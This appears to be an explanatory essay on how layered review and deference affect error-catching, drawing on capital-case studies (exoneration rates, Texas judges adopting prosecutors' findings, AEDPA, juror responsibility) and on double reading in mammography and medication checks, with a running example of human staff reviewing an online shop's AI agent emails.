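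Gross and colleagues tested how much this matters. They calculated that, after 21.4 years, officials would have exonerated 2.2% of everyone sentenced to death, executed 23.8% and resentenced 48.3%. They then assumed that none of the executed prisoners would ever have been exonerated, and that resentenced prisoners would have been exonerated at twice the 2.2% rate if they had stayed under a death sentence. Those assumptions give a total of 4.4%. The total would be 4.1% if about 3.9% of the resentenced prisoners would have been exonerated, and about 3.3% if only 2.2% of them would have been.

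The study calls 4.1% conservative, and that seems plausible, but much of the evidence that judges resentence people whose guilt they doubt is anecdotal.

If 10% of the exonerated prisoners were in fact guilty, the estimate falls to 3.7%, and if 20% were, it falls to 3.3%. The estimate could also be too low, because Gross and colleagues assumed that every innocent person who stayed under threat of execution for 21.4 years would have been exonerated by then. At least 216 people had been on death row for longer than that, and some of them may be innocent. Two earlier studies produced lower figures, but they did not correct for people leaving death row. Gross and O'Brien estimated at least 2.3% in 2008, and a study of murders that included rape estimated 3.3% from only 11 exonerations.

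All of these are far above the 0.027% error rate that Scalia gave for American criminal convictions in general. He divided the number of known exonerations, nearly all for murder or rape, by the number of all felony convictions, including those for burglary and tax evasion. His method also counts every undiscovered error as a correct conviction.

If 4.1% is right, about 307 of the 7,482 people were innocent, and the 117 who were exonerated make up roughly 38% of them. The share of innocent people whom the courts saved from execution should be higher, because a court can overturn an innocent man's death sentence for another reason, such as a faulty jury instruction, and leave him in prison for life. If the 1,320 people executed between 1977 and the time of the study had been innocent at the 4.1% rate, more than 50 innocent people would have been executed. Gross and colleagues believe the number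 is lower, but they consider it all but certain that several were innocent.

### The search slows once nobody faces execution

Prisoners no longer under threat of execution were exonerated at about one eighth the rate of those still under threat. Gross and colleagues compared prisoners at the same length of time after conviction and counted each as under threat until they left death row. The estimated ratio was 0.131, with a confidence interval of 0.064 to 0.266.

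Death row prisoners almost always have lawyers, while most other people have none after they are convicted. Judges are also more willing to listen when the alternative is an execution. Death sentences made up less than a tenth of 1% of American prison sentences, but about 12% of known exonerations between 1989 and early 2012. Glynn Simmons came off death row in 1977, when a Supreme Court decision reduced his sentence to life, and prosecutors dropped the case 46 years later.

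Part of the gap may arise because prisoners with the strongest evidence of innocence are cleared when they leave death row, which leaves fewer people who could prove their innocence among those serving life. The way Gross and colleagues sorted the cases also widens the gap. They counted John Thompson of Louisiana as under threat of execution because his challenge began on death row, although his sentence had been reduced to life before a jury acquitted him in 2003. That choice is sensible, since the death sentence had prompted the work on his case. These effects alone seem unlikely to explain an eightfold difference.

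Gross and colleagues conclude that most innocent people whom courts move from death row to a life sentence will probably never be cleared. By the usual test, a wrongful life sentence is easier to correct than an execution, but that helps little if nobody looks for the mistake. The online shop would have the same problem if it reviewed only its agent's emails, because a wrong delivery address would stay wrong until someone noticed.

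### How courts had ruled on people later cleared by DNA

DNA testing offers a rare chance to check reviewers' decisions against something close to the truth. In *Judging Innocence*, Garrett (2008) examined what courts had said about the earlier appeals of the first 200 people in the United States cleared by DNA tests after conviction. All had been convicted of rape or murder, and only a minority had been sentenced to death. Written court decisions existed for about two thirds of the 200.

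Courts had overturned 14% of these convictions before DNA proved the person's innocence. Without the capital cases, the rate was 9%.

To find out whether innocence had helped, Garrett paired each innocent person with a randomly chosen prisoner who had faced the same charges in the same state at about the same time, and whose case had involved no DNA testing. Courts overturned the convictions of 11 of the 121 innocent people and 12 of the 121 prisoners (10%) in the noncapital comparison group. The reviewers were no more likely to overturn the conviction of someone who was certainly innocent than that of a similar prisoner who was probably guilty.

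The comparison group may include some innocent people, which would hide part of any difference. With only 121 people in each group, chance could also hide an advantage of six or seven percentage points for the innocent. An innocent man who won his appeal and was then acquitted at a new trial would not have needed a DNA test, so the study would not include him. The 9% therefore probably understates how often courts rescue innocent people, but the correction would have to be very large to make it a good catch rate.

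Garrett's breakdown of the evidence helps to explain the result. Eyewitnesses had wrongly identified 79% of the 200, and no court reversed a conviction because of a challenge to an identification. Half of those who had falsely confessed challenged the confession on appeal, and none succeeded. Forensic evidence had helped to convict 57%, and challenges to it won six reversals. Informants had testified falsely against 35 people, but only 12 of them challenged the testimony, probably because the rest could not prove that the informant was lying.

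Before DNA testing, only a handful of the 200 exonerees told a court that they had new evidence of innocence, and none of them won a reversal. Legal limits on such claims partly explain this. But judges also considered the evidence of guilt directly when they decided whether a trial error had been harmless, and in several cases they called the evidence against an innocent person "overwhelming". The records they read contained mistaken eyewitnesses who sounded certain and false confessions that looked genuine, with nothing to contradict them.

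### The execution of Marcellus Williams

Missouri executed Marcellus Williams on September 24, 2024, for the murder of Felicia Gayle, who was stabbed to death in her home in 1998. The Death Penalty Information Center includes him among 21 people executed since the 1970s despite serious doubts about their guilt. It points out that no physical evidence tied him to the crime, that DNA on the knife wasn't his, and that the conviction depended on two witnesses who stood to gain from testifying. The local prosecutor asked a court to throw out the conviction, and Gayle's family supported a life sentence.

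The two witnesses, Williams's girlfriend and a man who had been in jail with him, both testified that he had confessed, and the state argued that they knew details the public did not. Police also found some of Gayle's belongings in a car Williams had used, and another man testified that Williams had sold him a laptop stolen from her house. Williams's lawyers said he had got the laptop from his girlfriend. The stolen property connected Williams to the burglary, although no forensic evidence connected him to the killing.

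Tests shortly before the execution also weakened the DNA evidence for the defence. They indicated that the DNA came from a trial prosecutor and an investigator, who had both handled the knife without gloves, so it did not point to another killer. Williams and the local prosecutor then agreed on a life sentence without parole, but the state attorney general objected and the Missouri Supreme Court blocked the deal.

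When Governor Mike Parson refused clemency, he stressed that no jury or court had ever found merit in Williams's claims of innocence. How much weight that agreement deserves depends on what each court had examined. Judges had also upheld the convictions of most of the people in Garrett's study, often several times. In Williams's case the central question was whether the witnesses were credible, and the knife had offered the best chance of an independent answer. But the people preparing the case for trial had contaminated the knife more than twenty years before the last reviewers asked what it could prove.

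## How deference to earlier rulings weakens later review

Agreement among several courts, as in Marcellus Williams's case, may be worth little more than a single opinion if each court relied on the one before. Some of the most detailed evidence of how this happens comes from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston and accounts for a disproportionate share of American executions.

### One draft and three courts

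In Texas post-conviction cases, a judge of the convicting court decides which facts the parties still dispute and how to settle them. The judge can do this on paper, usually with affidavits (sworn written statements), or at a hearing with live witnesses. Each side submits proposed findings, a numbered list of the factual and legal points it wants the judge to adopt. The judge must consider both lists before writing the court's own findings for the Court of Criminal Appeals.

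In *The Problem of "Rubber-Stamping" in State Capital Habeas Proceedings*, Steiker, Marcus and Posel (2018) compared the findings prosecutors proposed with the findings judges signed, to see how much of this work the judges did themselves. They gathered the available Harris County files since 1995, when the current procedure began, and had complete documents for 199 sets of findings. In 191 of these, the prosecutors had asked the judge to recommend against the prisoner.

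In 183 of the 191 contested sets of findings (96%), the judge adopted everything the prosecutors wrote, word for word. In 167, the judge left the heading unchanged, so the court's official findings were still titled as the prosecution's proposal. Judges recommended denying relief 185 times and wrote something of their own in only two of those cases. Of the 40 judges whose full record the researchers could trace, 34 had adopted every finding that prosecutors proposed to them in contested cases.

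Some judges signed the prosecutors' proposed findings very quickly. In Dexter Johnson's case, the judge adopted 61 findings and conclusions on the day the prosecutors filed them. Another judge adopted 169 on the day of filing, in a case whose record included a four-day hearing. Ray Freeney's judge signed 13 days before the deadline for submissions, before Freeney's lawyers had sent theirs. Roger McGowen's judge signed six days before the prosecutors filed their proposal, so he must have received it some other way. On one set, a judge wrote, "I think I've previously signed this". The files also contained sticky notes, including one in which a prosecutor asked a clerk not to send a proposal up because the prosecutor would give the judge a copy. The county's records often lack reliable filing dates, so these examples can't be used to estimate the typical delay.

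A judge could have copied the prosecutors' list after reading both sides' lists carefully, since many prisoners' claims are weak. But the prosecutors' lists averaged about 111 points each, and it is hard to believe that every point was right in 96% of cases. Steiker and colleagues also report that some of the adopted findings plainly contradict the record, and that the signed versions often kept spelling and numbering mistakes. The researchers work on capital defence and are openly critical of the Texas courts, but their main counts come from comparing one document with another.

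Live hearings could be confirmed in only 25 instances. In one case, the Court of Criminal Appeals ordered a live hearing, but the trial court collected more affidavits instead. The lack of live hearings matters because many disputes are about whom to believe. Clyde Smith's new lawyers said that his trial lawyer had never properly investigated his childhood, in which his mother and her five husbands had abused him. The trial lawyer answered in an affidavit that he had found nothing unusual in Smith's background. The prosecutors accepted the affidavit in their proposed findings, the judge signed them, and Texas executed Smith in 2006.

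Later courts seldom review a case afresh. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals gives "almost total deference" to a trial judge's findings about past events if the record supports them, even when they rest on affidavits alone. It often adopts all of the judge's findings in a standard two-page order. A 2002 study by the Texas Defender Service, which Steiker and colleagues cite, found that it had done so in 92% of the cases examined. The findings then usually become the official facts of the case in federal court, where judges must also defer to them.

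A prosecutor can therefore write a statement about what a trial lawyer did, and three courts can rely on it without any judge questioning that lawyer. Steiker and colleagues argue that this also weakens later claims, because defence lawyers have less reason to pay for a thorough investigation if they expect the judge to sign the prosecutor's draft. Judges then become more confident that such claims have no merit. Prosecutors and newspapers also list the many stages of review before each execution, which reassures the public more than it should.

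### What the 1996 statute changed

Federal judges have always had some reasons to respect state rulings, but Congress made the duty much stronger in 1996 with the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, usually shortened to AEDPA. Before then, as a passage quoted by the Congressional Research Service puts it, federal habeas was "the most controversial and friction producing issue" between federal and state courts. King, Cheesman and Ostrom (2007), in *Habeas Litigation in U.S. District Courts*, a study funded by the Justice Department, explain that the law's aims were to reduce delay and make convictions more final, particularly in capital cases. Its main rules are:

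- A prisoner has one year to file a federal petition after the state appeal ends. The clock stops while a properly filed state post-conviction case is under way.
- A prisoner gets one petition, with narrow exceptions.
- A federal judge can't hold a hearing on facts that the prisoner failed to develop in state court, again with narrow exceptions.
- If a state court has ruled on a claim, a federal judge can grant relief only if that ruling contradicted Supreme Court precedent, applied it unreasonably, or rested on an unreasonable view of the facts.

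The last rule changes the question the reviewer answers. A federal judge may be convinced that the state court was wrong and still have to uphold its decision, because the Supreme Court has read "unreasonable" to mean that no fair-minded judge could agree with the state court. If the online shop gave a second member of staff the same instruction, that person would have to decide whether a sensible colleague could think the agent had opened the right customer's record, rather than whether it actually had. Since the two customers share a surname, the answer might well be yes, and the email would go to the courier.

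An older rule, procedural default, also keeps many claims out. A prisoner who failed to raise a claim properly in state court usually cannot raise it in federal court. King and colleagues found that federal judges had rejected at least one claim on this ground in 53% of the capital cases they had finished. They found only one case in which a judge excused a default out of concern that the prisoner might be innocent. *Dame Too Late* (2024), a legal note on defaults in capital cases, argues that courts should excuse a default when the strength of the claim is beyond fair-minded disagreement.

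The statute does not seem to have made individual cases faster. Capital cases that finished in federal district court took 29 months on average, up from 15 before 1996, although each prisoner may now file fewer petitions.

### New evidence of innocence

Deference can block a claim of innocence even without AEDPA, as Leonel Herrera's case shows. A Texas jury convicted him in 1982 of killing a police officer. Ten years later, he produced affidavits naming his brother, who had since died, as the killer. The Supreme Court told him to seek clemency.

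In *Herrera v. Collins*, six justices ruled against Leonel Herrera, who claimed he was innocent, and Texas executed him in May 1993. The justices assumed for the sake of argument that the Constitution would forbid executing someone who made a truly persuasive case for innocence and had no state process left, but said the standard of proof would be "extraordinarily high". Herrera's affidavits were late, inconsistent and mostly second-hand, while the trial evidence against him was strong. The Court also doubted that a new trial would be more reliable than the first, since witnesses forget and evidence disappears.

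None of the 33 death row prisoners who won relief in King and colleagues' sample won because a federal judge found them innocent. Yet prisoners who presented new evidence of innocence were about 10 to 12 percentage points more likely to win on some other ground, after the researchers allowed for other differences between the cases. This may be because judges who doubt a prisoner's guilt look harder for a legal error they can act on.

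Courts often need new evidence to find an error, and in *Shinn v. Ramirez* (2022) the Supreme Court made such evidence harder to use. One of the two prisoners in the case, Barry Jones, was on Arizona's death row for the murder of his girlfriend's four-year-old daughter. His trial lawyer had failed to investigate medical evidence about when the girl was injured, and his state post-conviction lawyer had then failed to raise that failure in court. After a seven-day hearing, a federal judge concluded that the trial lawyer's failure had undermined the verdict and ordered Arizona to retry Jones or release him.

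The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. It held that under AEDPA, a prisoner is generally responsible for his state post-conviction lawyer's failure to develop the facts, even if the lawyer was incompetent. The federal judge therefore could not use the evidence uncovered at the hearing. Jones left prison in 2023 after pleading guilty to second-degree murder for failing to get the girl medical care.

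In Jones's case, the later reviewer had better evidence than any earlier one but had to ignore it. Courts in Harris County usually defer without looking at the evidence, while *Shinn* can require a court to disregard evidence it has already seen.

### Success rates before and after 1996

The law professors Eric Freedman and David Dow measured how often federal courts granted relief to death row prisoners after AEDPA. The rate fell from about 40% before the statute to 12% between 2000 and 2006, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Since 1996 federal courts have cut back in granting any relief*. It varied widely between the regional federal circuits. *Reversal Rates in Capital Cases in Texas, 2000-2020* (Dow and Newberry, 2020) gives the earlier study's figures as under 2% in the Fourth Circuit (including Virginia and the Carolinas), under 4% in the Fifth (including Texas),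 and about 35% in the Ninth (California and other western states).

Dow and Newberry then followed the 282 people who arrived on Texas's death row from 2000 to 2019, checking the outcome of each case up to February 2020.

| Stage in Texas | Cases decided | Prisoner won | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct appeal | 262 | 15 | 5.7% |
| State post-conviction review | 214 | 12 | 5.6% |
| Federal habeas review | 151 | 1 | 0.7% |

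Dow and Newberry compare these single-digit rates with an earlier era in which prisoners won two thirds of the time. The comparison exaggerates the drop, because the two-thirds figure combines all stages of review, while each single-digit rate covers only one. If the three Texas rates are applied in turn to 100 death sentences, courts would overturn about 12. Liebman and colleagues' equivalent national figure was 68, so the drop is still very large. Some Texas cases were unfinished, and one prisoner had won in the federal appeals court before its full bench agreed to rehear the case.

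### Why success rates fell

Like any change in reversal rates, the fall could reflect weaker review, better trials or a different mix of cases.

Improvements in trials after 1996 can't explain much of the low success rate that King and colleagues found. They studied 368 capital petitions filed from 2000 to 2002 in 13 busy federal districts, where district judges had granted relief in 33 of the 267 cases they had finished (12.4%). The state judgments were 7.4 years old on average when the petitions arrived, so the typical trial took place in the early or middle 1990s. But trials may already have improved by the early 1990s. The earlier 40% success rate came from cases that had finished federal review by 1995, many of them tried in the 1970s and 1980s, when the Supreme Court was still rewriting the rules.

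The two samples also differ in how far the cases had gone. The 40% figure covers cases that had been through the federal appeals courts, while King and colleagues looked only at district judges' decisions. About a quarter of their cases were still open, and successful cases tend to take longer, so their 12.4% was likely to rise. They thought it very unlikely to get near 40%, which would have required about 139 grants instead of 33.

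Changes in the law about who can be executed have raised prisoners' success rate. The Supreme Court barred the execution of people with intellectual disabilities in 2002, and of people who were under 18 at the time of the crime in 2005. Of the 33 prisoners who won, nine did so under these rulings or another 2002 decision about who may decide the facts behind a death sentence. Without those nine wins, the success rate would be about 9%, so success on other claims fell by more than the overall rate did.

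The Texas figures show that AEDPA can't be the whole explanation. The statute limits only federal judges, yet the state's own courts granted relief in fewer than 6% of the cases they decided at each stage. Either Texas trials had become unusually sound or Texas judges were reluctant to find errors. Dow and Newberry favour the second explanation because the US Supreme Court repeatedly reversed both the Texas court and the Fifth Circuit in this period for reading its capital rulings too narrowly. Those reversals are good evidence that some denials were wrong, but there are too few of them to show how many.

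Rates of relief differ between places, which suggests that reviewers matter a great deal. In King and colleagues' sample, judges granted relief in six of eight finished cases in eastern Pennsylvania and six of 82 in southern Texas, under the same federal statute. Location still mattered after the researchers allowed for the type and number of claims and whether the judge held a hearing. They had no direct measure of the quality of the original trials, so part of the difference may come from the cases.

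Reviewers may also respond to the stakes. Parker's *An Empirical Comparison of Capital and Noncapital Guilt-Phase Determinations* analysed 1,368 votes by federal appellate judges in murder cases between 2013 and 2017. The judges were more likely to grant relief on claims about guilt when the prisoner faced execution than when he was serving life. The same deferential statute governs both groups of prisoners, so it apparently leaves judges some room to examine claims more closely when the punishment is irreversible.

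King and colleagues also tested the effect of the deferential standard more directly. Federal judges sometimes apply a different standard, for example because the state court never ruled on the claim. Prisoners won 17% of cases when the judge used a different standard for at least one claim, compared with 11% when the judge used only the deferential one. After allowing for location and other factors, however, the researchers found no significant link between the standard and the chance of relief.

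That result seriously weakens the claim that the wording of the standard explains the whole fall. But a sample with only 33 successes could easily miss a moderate effect, and judges did not choose the standard at random. The comparison also can't detect any effect deference has before the ruling, such as discouraging an investigation or keeping new evidence out.

Hearings were much more clearly linked to success. Prisoners who got a federal court hearing were 21 to 32 percentage points more likely to win than otherwise similar prisoners who did not. Hearings were held in 9.5% of capital cases in the sample, compared with 19% in an earlier study of cases before AEDPA. Judges may hold hearings mainly when a claim already looks strong, so the gap in success rates doesn't measure how much a hearing helps. Still, the gap is consistent with the Harris County evidence, where judges resolved most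 disputes on paper.

Review probably became weaker after 1996, and restrictions on new evidence may have mattered at least as much as the instruction to respect state judges' conclusions. Nobody knows how much of the fall from 40% to 12% they account for. A convincing test would give the same case files to judges working under different standards, but nobody appears to have run one.

### Reasons to defer

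The strongest argument for deference is that a judge who watches a witness testify has more information than an appeal judge who reads the transcript a year later. The trial judge can notice hesitation, hear the answers to unexpected questions and ask for clarification. If the appeal judge decides the question afresh, some of the changes will replace correct findings with wrong ones.

The argument for deference depends on the first judge having seen the witnesses. When the trial judge decides from affidavits, the next court can read the same affidavits just as well. Texas law does let a judge use personal memories of the case, but that helps only a judge who was there. In one Harris County case, a newly elected judge adopted 243 of the prosecutors' findings on the third day of his term. The judge he had replaced signed an identical copy two weeks later, after leaving office.

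Workload is another reason for deference. The capital petitions that King and colleagues studied raised 28 claims on average, and deciding all of them again from the evidence would take a great deal of work. Much of that work would be spent on weak claims, since petitions with fewer claims were more likely to succeed. A court could limit the work by re-examining only a few disputed facts, especially those on which the result depends.

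Finality matters because victims' families have to live through each new proceeding and states want their judgments to stand. As the Court argued in *Herrera*, reopening an old case doesn't guarantee a more accurate answer. But courts can give finality too much weight. Smith (2026), in *Court of Criminal Appeals Rejects Appeal Tied to Judge-Prosecutor Affair*, reports that the Texas court voted five to four not to consider the case of a man serving 99 years for attempted murder, who said that the judge and prosecutor at his 1992 trial had been having a secret affair. Presiding Judge David Schenck wrote in dissent that the majority had put finality ahead of a fundamental breakdown in due process.

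India requires fresh review of every death sentence. A trial court can impose the sentence, but nobody can carry it out until the state's High Court confirms it, whether or not the prisoner appeals. The High Court judges must reassess the evidence for themselves. They can call for more evidence, acquit the prisoner, order a new trial or substitute a lesser sentence. In 2023, Indian trial courts imposed 120 death sentences and the High Courts confirmed one, according to the annual statistics of Project 39A, a research group at National Law University, Delhi.

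Those numbers describe different groups of prisoners, because most of the High Courts' decisions concerned sentences from earlier years. The High Courts can also replace a death sentence because they think it too severe, whereas an American appeal court usually must find a legal error. The low number of confirmations may reflect careful review, poor trial decisions or both. Still, the High Courts show that a court system can require fresh review of its most serious punishment, and that judges who have to decide for themselves often reach a different decision from the trial court.

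### When the Texas court declined to defer

Steiker and colleagues say that the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals adopts trial judges' recommendations almost without exception unless the judges recommend relief, and they list several Harris County cases in which the court refused relief that a judge had recommended. One prisoner, Bobby Moore, had persuaded the trial judge that he had an intellectual disability. The Court of Criminal Appeals rejected the judge's recommendation in 2015, and the US Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2017. When the Texas court reached the same result again, the Supreme Court reversed it again.

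The most prominent recent example is the case of Melissa Lucio, whom a Texas jury convicted in 2008 of murdering her two-year-old daughter, Mariah. Prosecutors said Lucio had beaten the child, whose body was covered in bruises. Lucio's lawyers say Mariah died from a fall down a steep staircase two days earlier. In 2022, two days before the planned execution, the Court of Criminal Appeals stopped it and sent the case back to the trial court.

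Judge Arturo Nelson, who had presided over the original trial, ruled for Lucio on every claim he considered. According to The Texas Tribune, five of her other children had told police that their mother was not physically abusive and that Mariah had fallen on the stairs, but prosecutors had not given the interviews to the defence. The current district attorney agreed that this violated Lucio's rights. Nelson also found clear and convincing evidence that the fall had caused the fatal injury. His 62-page ruling concluded that Lucio was "actually innocent", according to ABC News' *Texas appeals court rejects ruling of innocence for woman on death* (2026).

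On September 24, 2026, the Court of Criminal Appeals rejected all of Nelson's findings by five votes to four. The majority wrote that they "exclusively reflect Applicant's interpretation of the evidence and are often unsupported" (Runnels, 2026, *Lower court's findings on Melissa Lucio's innocence struck down*). The court also held that Lucio had failed to show that prosecutors withheld evidence that could have changed the verdict (Ardary, 2026, *Texas court rejects death row inmate Melissa Lucio's bid for new trial*). Judge David Newell, who dissented, criticised the majority for ignoring the prosecutors' own concession that they had withheld important evidence.

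The majority's reason is legitimate. Even "almost total deference" applies only to findings that the record supports, and a reviewer should reject a one-sided account of the evidence. But the same objection would apply to many of the 183 sets of findings that Harris County judges copied from prosecutors. Closeness to the witnesses, the usual reason for deference, was also a reason to defer to Nelson, who had watched the original trial.

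The court sometimes also defers to findings that favor the prisoner. Texas allows a prisoner to win on innocence alone, under a standard that drew partly on *Herrera*. Schenck (2025), in *Ex parte Travis Cobb*, questions that reliance on federal law while agreeing that Cobb should win. In *Moreno, Marshall*, the court granted relief after accepting a trial judge's finding, made after a live hearing, that a witness had truthfully withdrawn an accusation. In *CCA Decision Overturning Mejia Convictions Based on Actual Innocence* (Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, 2026), it accepted another finding of innocence, eight months before the Lucio ruling. But neither prisoner in these last two cases was facing execution, and a few cases can't show whether the court treats findings for the two sides differently. To find out, researchers would have to count how often it rejects each kind and independently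 check which findings the evidence supported.

Lucio's lawyers say they will now go to federal court. Judges there will have to apply AEDPA's deferential standard to the state's final decision, which is the majority's ruling rather than Nelson's.

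## How people check when they are one reviewer among several

Federal judges will defer to the Texas court in Melissa Lucio's case because a statute requires them to. People also go along with each other's decisions without such a rule, and knowing that someone else will check or has already checked can change how carefully they work.

Suppose the online shop requires two members of staff to approve each email its agent writes, and both approve one about the wrong customer. The second reviewer may have skimmed the email because the first reviewer had already read it. She may have read it properly but taken his approval as a sign that the record was right. Or she may have spotted the mistake and kept quiet because he is her manager. He may have skimmed it too, knowing that she would see it next. The remedy depends on which of these happened. Hiding his decision from her would help if it had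 swayed her or if she didn't want to contradict him, but it wouldn't stop either of them skimming.

### Jurors who expect a later review

In *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a case in which jurors had been told that other people would check their work. Bobby Caldwell had shot and killed the owner of a grocery store while robbing it. His lawyers told the jurors that his life was in their hands. The prosecutor called this unfair and told them, "your decision is not the final decision". The trial judge added that they ought to know about the automatic appeal. The jurors sentenced Caldwell to death, and the Mississippi Supreme Court split four to four, which left the sentence in place.

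The US Supreme Court threw out the death sentence by five votes to three. Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion held that a death sentence can't stand if the state has led the jury to believe that responsibility for the decision lies elsewhere. An appeal court is badly placed to consider mercy, because a transcript captures little of what might move a jury, and the court starts by presuming that the jury was right. Jurors who leave the decision to the appeal judges are therefore leaving it to people who won't really make it, and a prisoner could be executed without anyone having decided that he should be. Jurors with doubts might also vote for death to condemn the crime, trusting a court to correct them. And since an appeal court can't turn a life sentence into a death sentence, a jury that wants to pass the decision on can do so only by choosing death.

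Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who cast the fifth vote, objected to the prosecutor's remarks only because they were misleading. She thought states could give jurors accurate information about appeals. In a 1994 case she accepted that such information might weaken jurors' sense of responsibility, "though we can never know for sure".

The Capital Jury Project, which began in 1990, asked jurors about this directly. Its researchers interviewed 1,198 jurors from 353 capital trials in 14 states, choosing the trials so that about half had ended in a death sentence. *Affidavit of Wanda Foglia* (Foglia, 2024) sets out the full results. Foglia, who worked on the project and often testifies about it as an expert witness, wrote the affidavit for a capital case in Kansas.

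The interviewers asked jurors to rank five options by how responsible each was for the defendant's punishment. Of the 1,095 who ranked all five, 49% put the defendant first and 33% the law. Only 9% put the jury first and 6% the individual juror. These answers are hard to interpret, because a juror can believe that a murderer brought the sentence on himself and still have thought hard about the decision.

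Researchers also asked jurors how they had divided responsibility between themselves and the judges who would review their decision. *The Capital Jury Project* (Bowers, 1995) gives early results from 655 jurors in seven states.

| Whose responsibility was it whether the defendant lived or died? | All jurors | Death cases | Life cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly the jury's | 27% | 24% | 31% |
| Mostly the jury's, unless a court overrules it | 30% | 32% | 27% |
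| Partly the jury's and partly the reviewing courts' | 24% | 26% | 22% |
| Mostly the judge's and appeal courts' | 19% | 18% | 20% |

Bowers thinks the jurors in death cases show the danger that the Supreme Court described in *Caldwell*, because they were less likely than jurors in life cases to accept full responsibility. But the gap is only about seven percentage points, and jurors in life cases were slightly more likely to assign most of the responsibility to judges. The interviews also took place after the verdict, so jurors who had voted for death may have played down their part. And many of the jurors who said they shared responsibility were right, since courts do overrule juries.

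Jurors also seem to feel more responsible when they have more power over the sentence. In Alabama and Florida, where judges could override the jury's choice of sentence, 10% of jurors named the jury or themselves as most responsible, compared with 17% in the five early states where the jury's choice was binding.

Indiana juries also only recommended a sentence, which the judge could reject. *Where's the Buck?* (Hoffmann, 1995) quotes jurors who used the judge's power to reject it to persuade colleagues who were reluctant to vote for death. One said of a woman who gave in that it "seemed to clear her conscience". Another juror found that it eased her own guilt, although she knew that judges usually followed the jury. A third recommended death and the judge imposed it, but she told the interviewer that the decision hadn't been hers to make.

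One Indiana jury, by contrast, recommended life and left it to the judge to impose death. A woman on the jury refused to convict if it meant being responsible for a death sentence, so the jurors found the defendant guilty and unanimously recommended life. A juror told the interviewer that they had strongly hoped the judge would overrule them, and the judge did. Indiana juries could pass the decision on with either recommendation, while Mississippi juries could do so only by choosing death. Whether expecting a review makes the first decision harsher or more lenient may therefore depend on which decisions the reviewer can change.

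These stories don't show how often the expectation of review changes a sentence, and Hoffmann says the interviews can't establish this. Indiana jurors had other ways to avoid feeling responsible. They told reluctant colleagues that the law required death, or reminded them of saying during jury selection that they could vote for it. Many capital jurors sincerely misunderstood the law on this point. In the project's full results, 44% wrongly thought they had to choose death if the crime was "heinous, vile, or depraved".

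The psychologist Steven Sherman (1995), in a commentary also titled *The Capital Jury Project*, predicts that the more chances there are to appeal, the less responsible jurors will feel and the more often they will choose a death sentence. If he is right, adding review stages would cause some of the errors that those stages have to catch. Sherman bases the prediction mainly on research about bystanders and group decisions. To test it directly, researchers would have to show mock jurors the same case and vary what the jurors were told about appeals.

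A juror or an employee who expects a reviewer to trace mistakes back to her might instead feel more responsible and take more care. Sherman cites research on accountability in which people who felt responsible took longer over their judgments and relied less on shortcuts. Sherman also concedes that nobody has an objective standard for the right number of death sentences, so even a clear rise wouldn't prove that jurors were deciding worse.

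### Second readers of mammograms

Breast screening provides better evidence about accuracy, because later tests and diagnoses show which decisions were wrong. In many European programmes, two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, and decide whether to recall her for further tests. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) found that adding a second reader who worked independently in a Dutch programme raised the number of cancers detected from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 screens. It also raised the share of women recalled from 3.0% to 3.6%. Fewer than one in six of the extra women recalled had a cancer that the first reader alone would have missed.

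Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, studied the effect of letting the second reader see the first reader's decision. They used records of 1,119,191 women screened at 43 English centres between 2012 and 2014. For 34% of the women, the software hid the first reader's decision from the second reader (blinding). If the two readers disagreed, a third reader or a small group decided.

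| | First decision hidden | First decision visible |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader recalls, when the first reader did (woman's first screening) | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Second reader recalls, when the first reader did not (woman's first screening) | 2.33% | 2.32% |
| Catch rate for cancer, after any third opinion | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Recalls that found no cancer, per 1,000 women screened | 30.8 | 33.0 |

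For this catch rate, a cancer counts as missed if the woman was not recalled and doctors diagnosed it within three years of the screening.

Second readers agreed with a colleague's decision to recall a woman about five percentage points more often when they could see it. Agreement usually sends the woman straight for tests, so some women lost the chance of a third opinion that might have spared them the recall. Seeing that a colleague had found nothing made no measurable difference to how often second readers agreed, and hiding colleagues' decisions didn't measurably change the rate at which cancers were caught. If seeing the decisions affected accuracy at all, it caused false alarms rather than missed cancers.

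Even that effect is uncertain, because nobody assigned the centres at random to hide or show the first decision. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded (5.09% against 5.35%), even though first readers had no earlier decision to see in either case. The centres that used blinding may have had more experienced readers or different patients, or first readers may recall more women when they know a colleague will see their answer. Cooper and colleagues found a similar difference in recall rates at six centres that used both methods, which makes it less likely that differences between centres fully explain the result.

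An earlier Dutch study, which Cooper and colleagues summarise, found a much larger effect on missed cancers. Readers caught 83.1% of cancers when the second reader couldn't see the first reader's decision and 75.5% when they could. In that programme a woman was recalled if either reader wanted it, so a second reader who agreed with a recall changed nothing. If seeing the first decision did lower the catch rate, second readers must have accepted too many wrong all-clears. The English second readers showed no sign of doing that.

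It isn't clear why the two studies differ. In the Dutch study, the number of cancers found per 1,000 screens was not significantly different with and without blinding, so the result depends heavily on how many cancers appeared between screenings. It also depends on how disagreements are settled. When the Dutch researchers later had a third reader judge the disputed cases, the readers caught 76% of cancers with blinding and 72.7% without, a gap less than half the original size.

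### Double checks of hospital medication

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse compares the medicine with the original order before learning what the first nurse concluded. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research on the practice, reports that this almost never happens. It cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. Most were "primed", meaning that something the first nurse had said or done influenced the second.

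Primed checks did not significantly reduce medication errors in that study, though they may have a modest benefit that is hard to detect. The study also included few independent checks, so it offers little evidence that those would have worked better.

Other hospital evidence is mixed. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* links double checks to a 30% lower risk of missed doses. But it also cites a systematic review that found too little evidence to say whether two checkers make fewer errors than one. Most of the studies in that review did not define an independent check or did not look at whether nurses carried one out, so the double checks they studied may have differed little from single checks.

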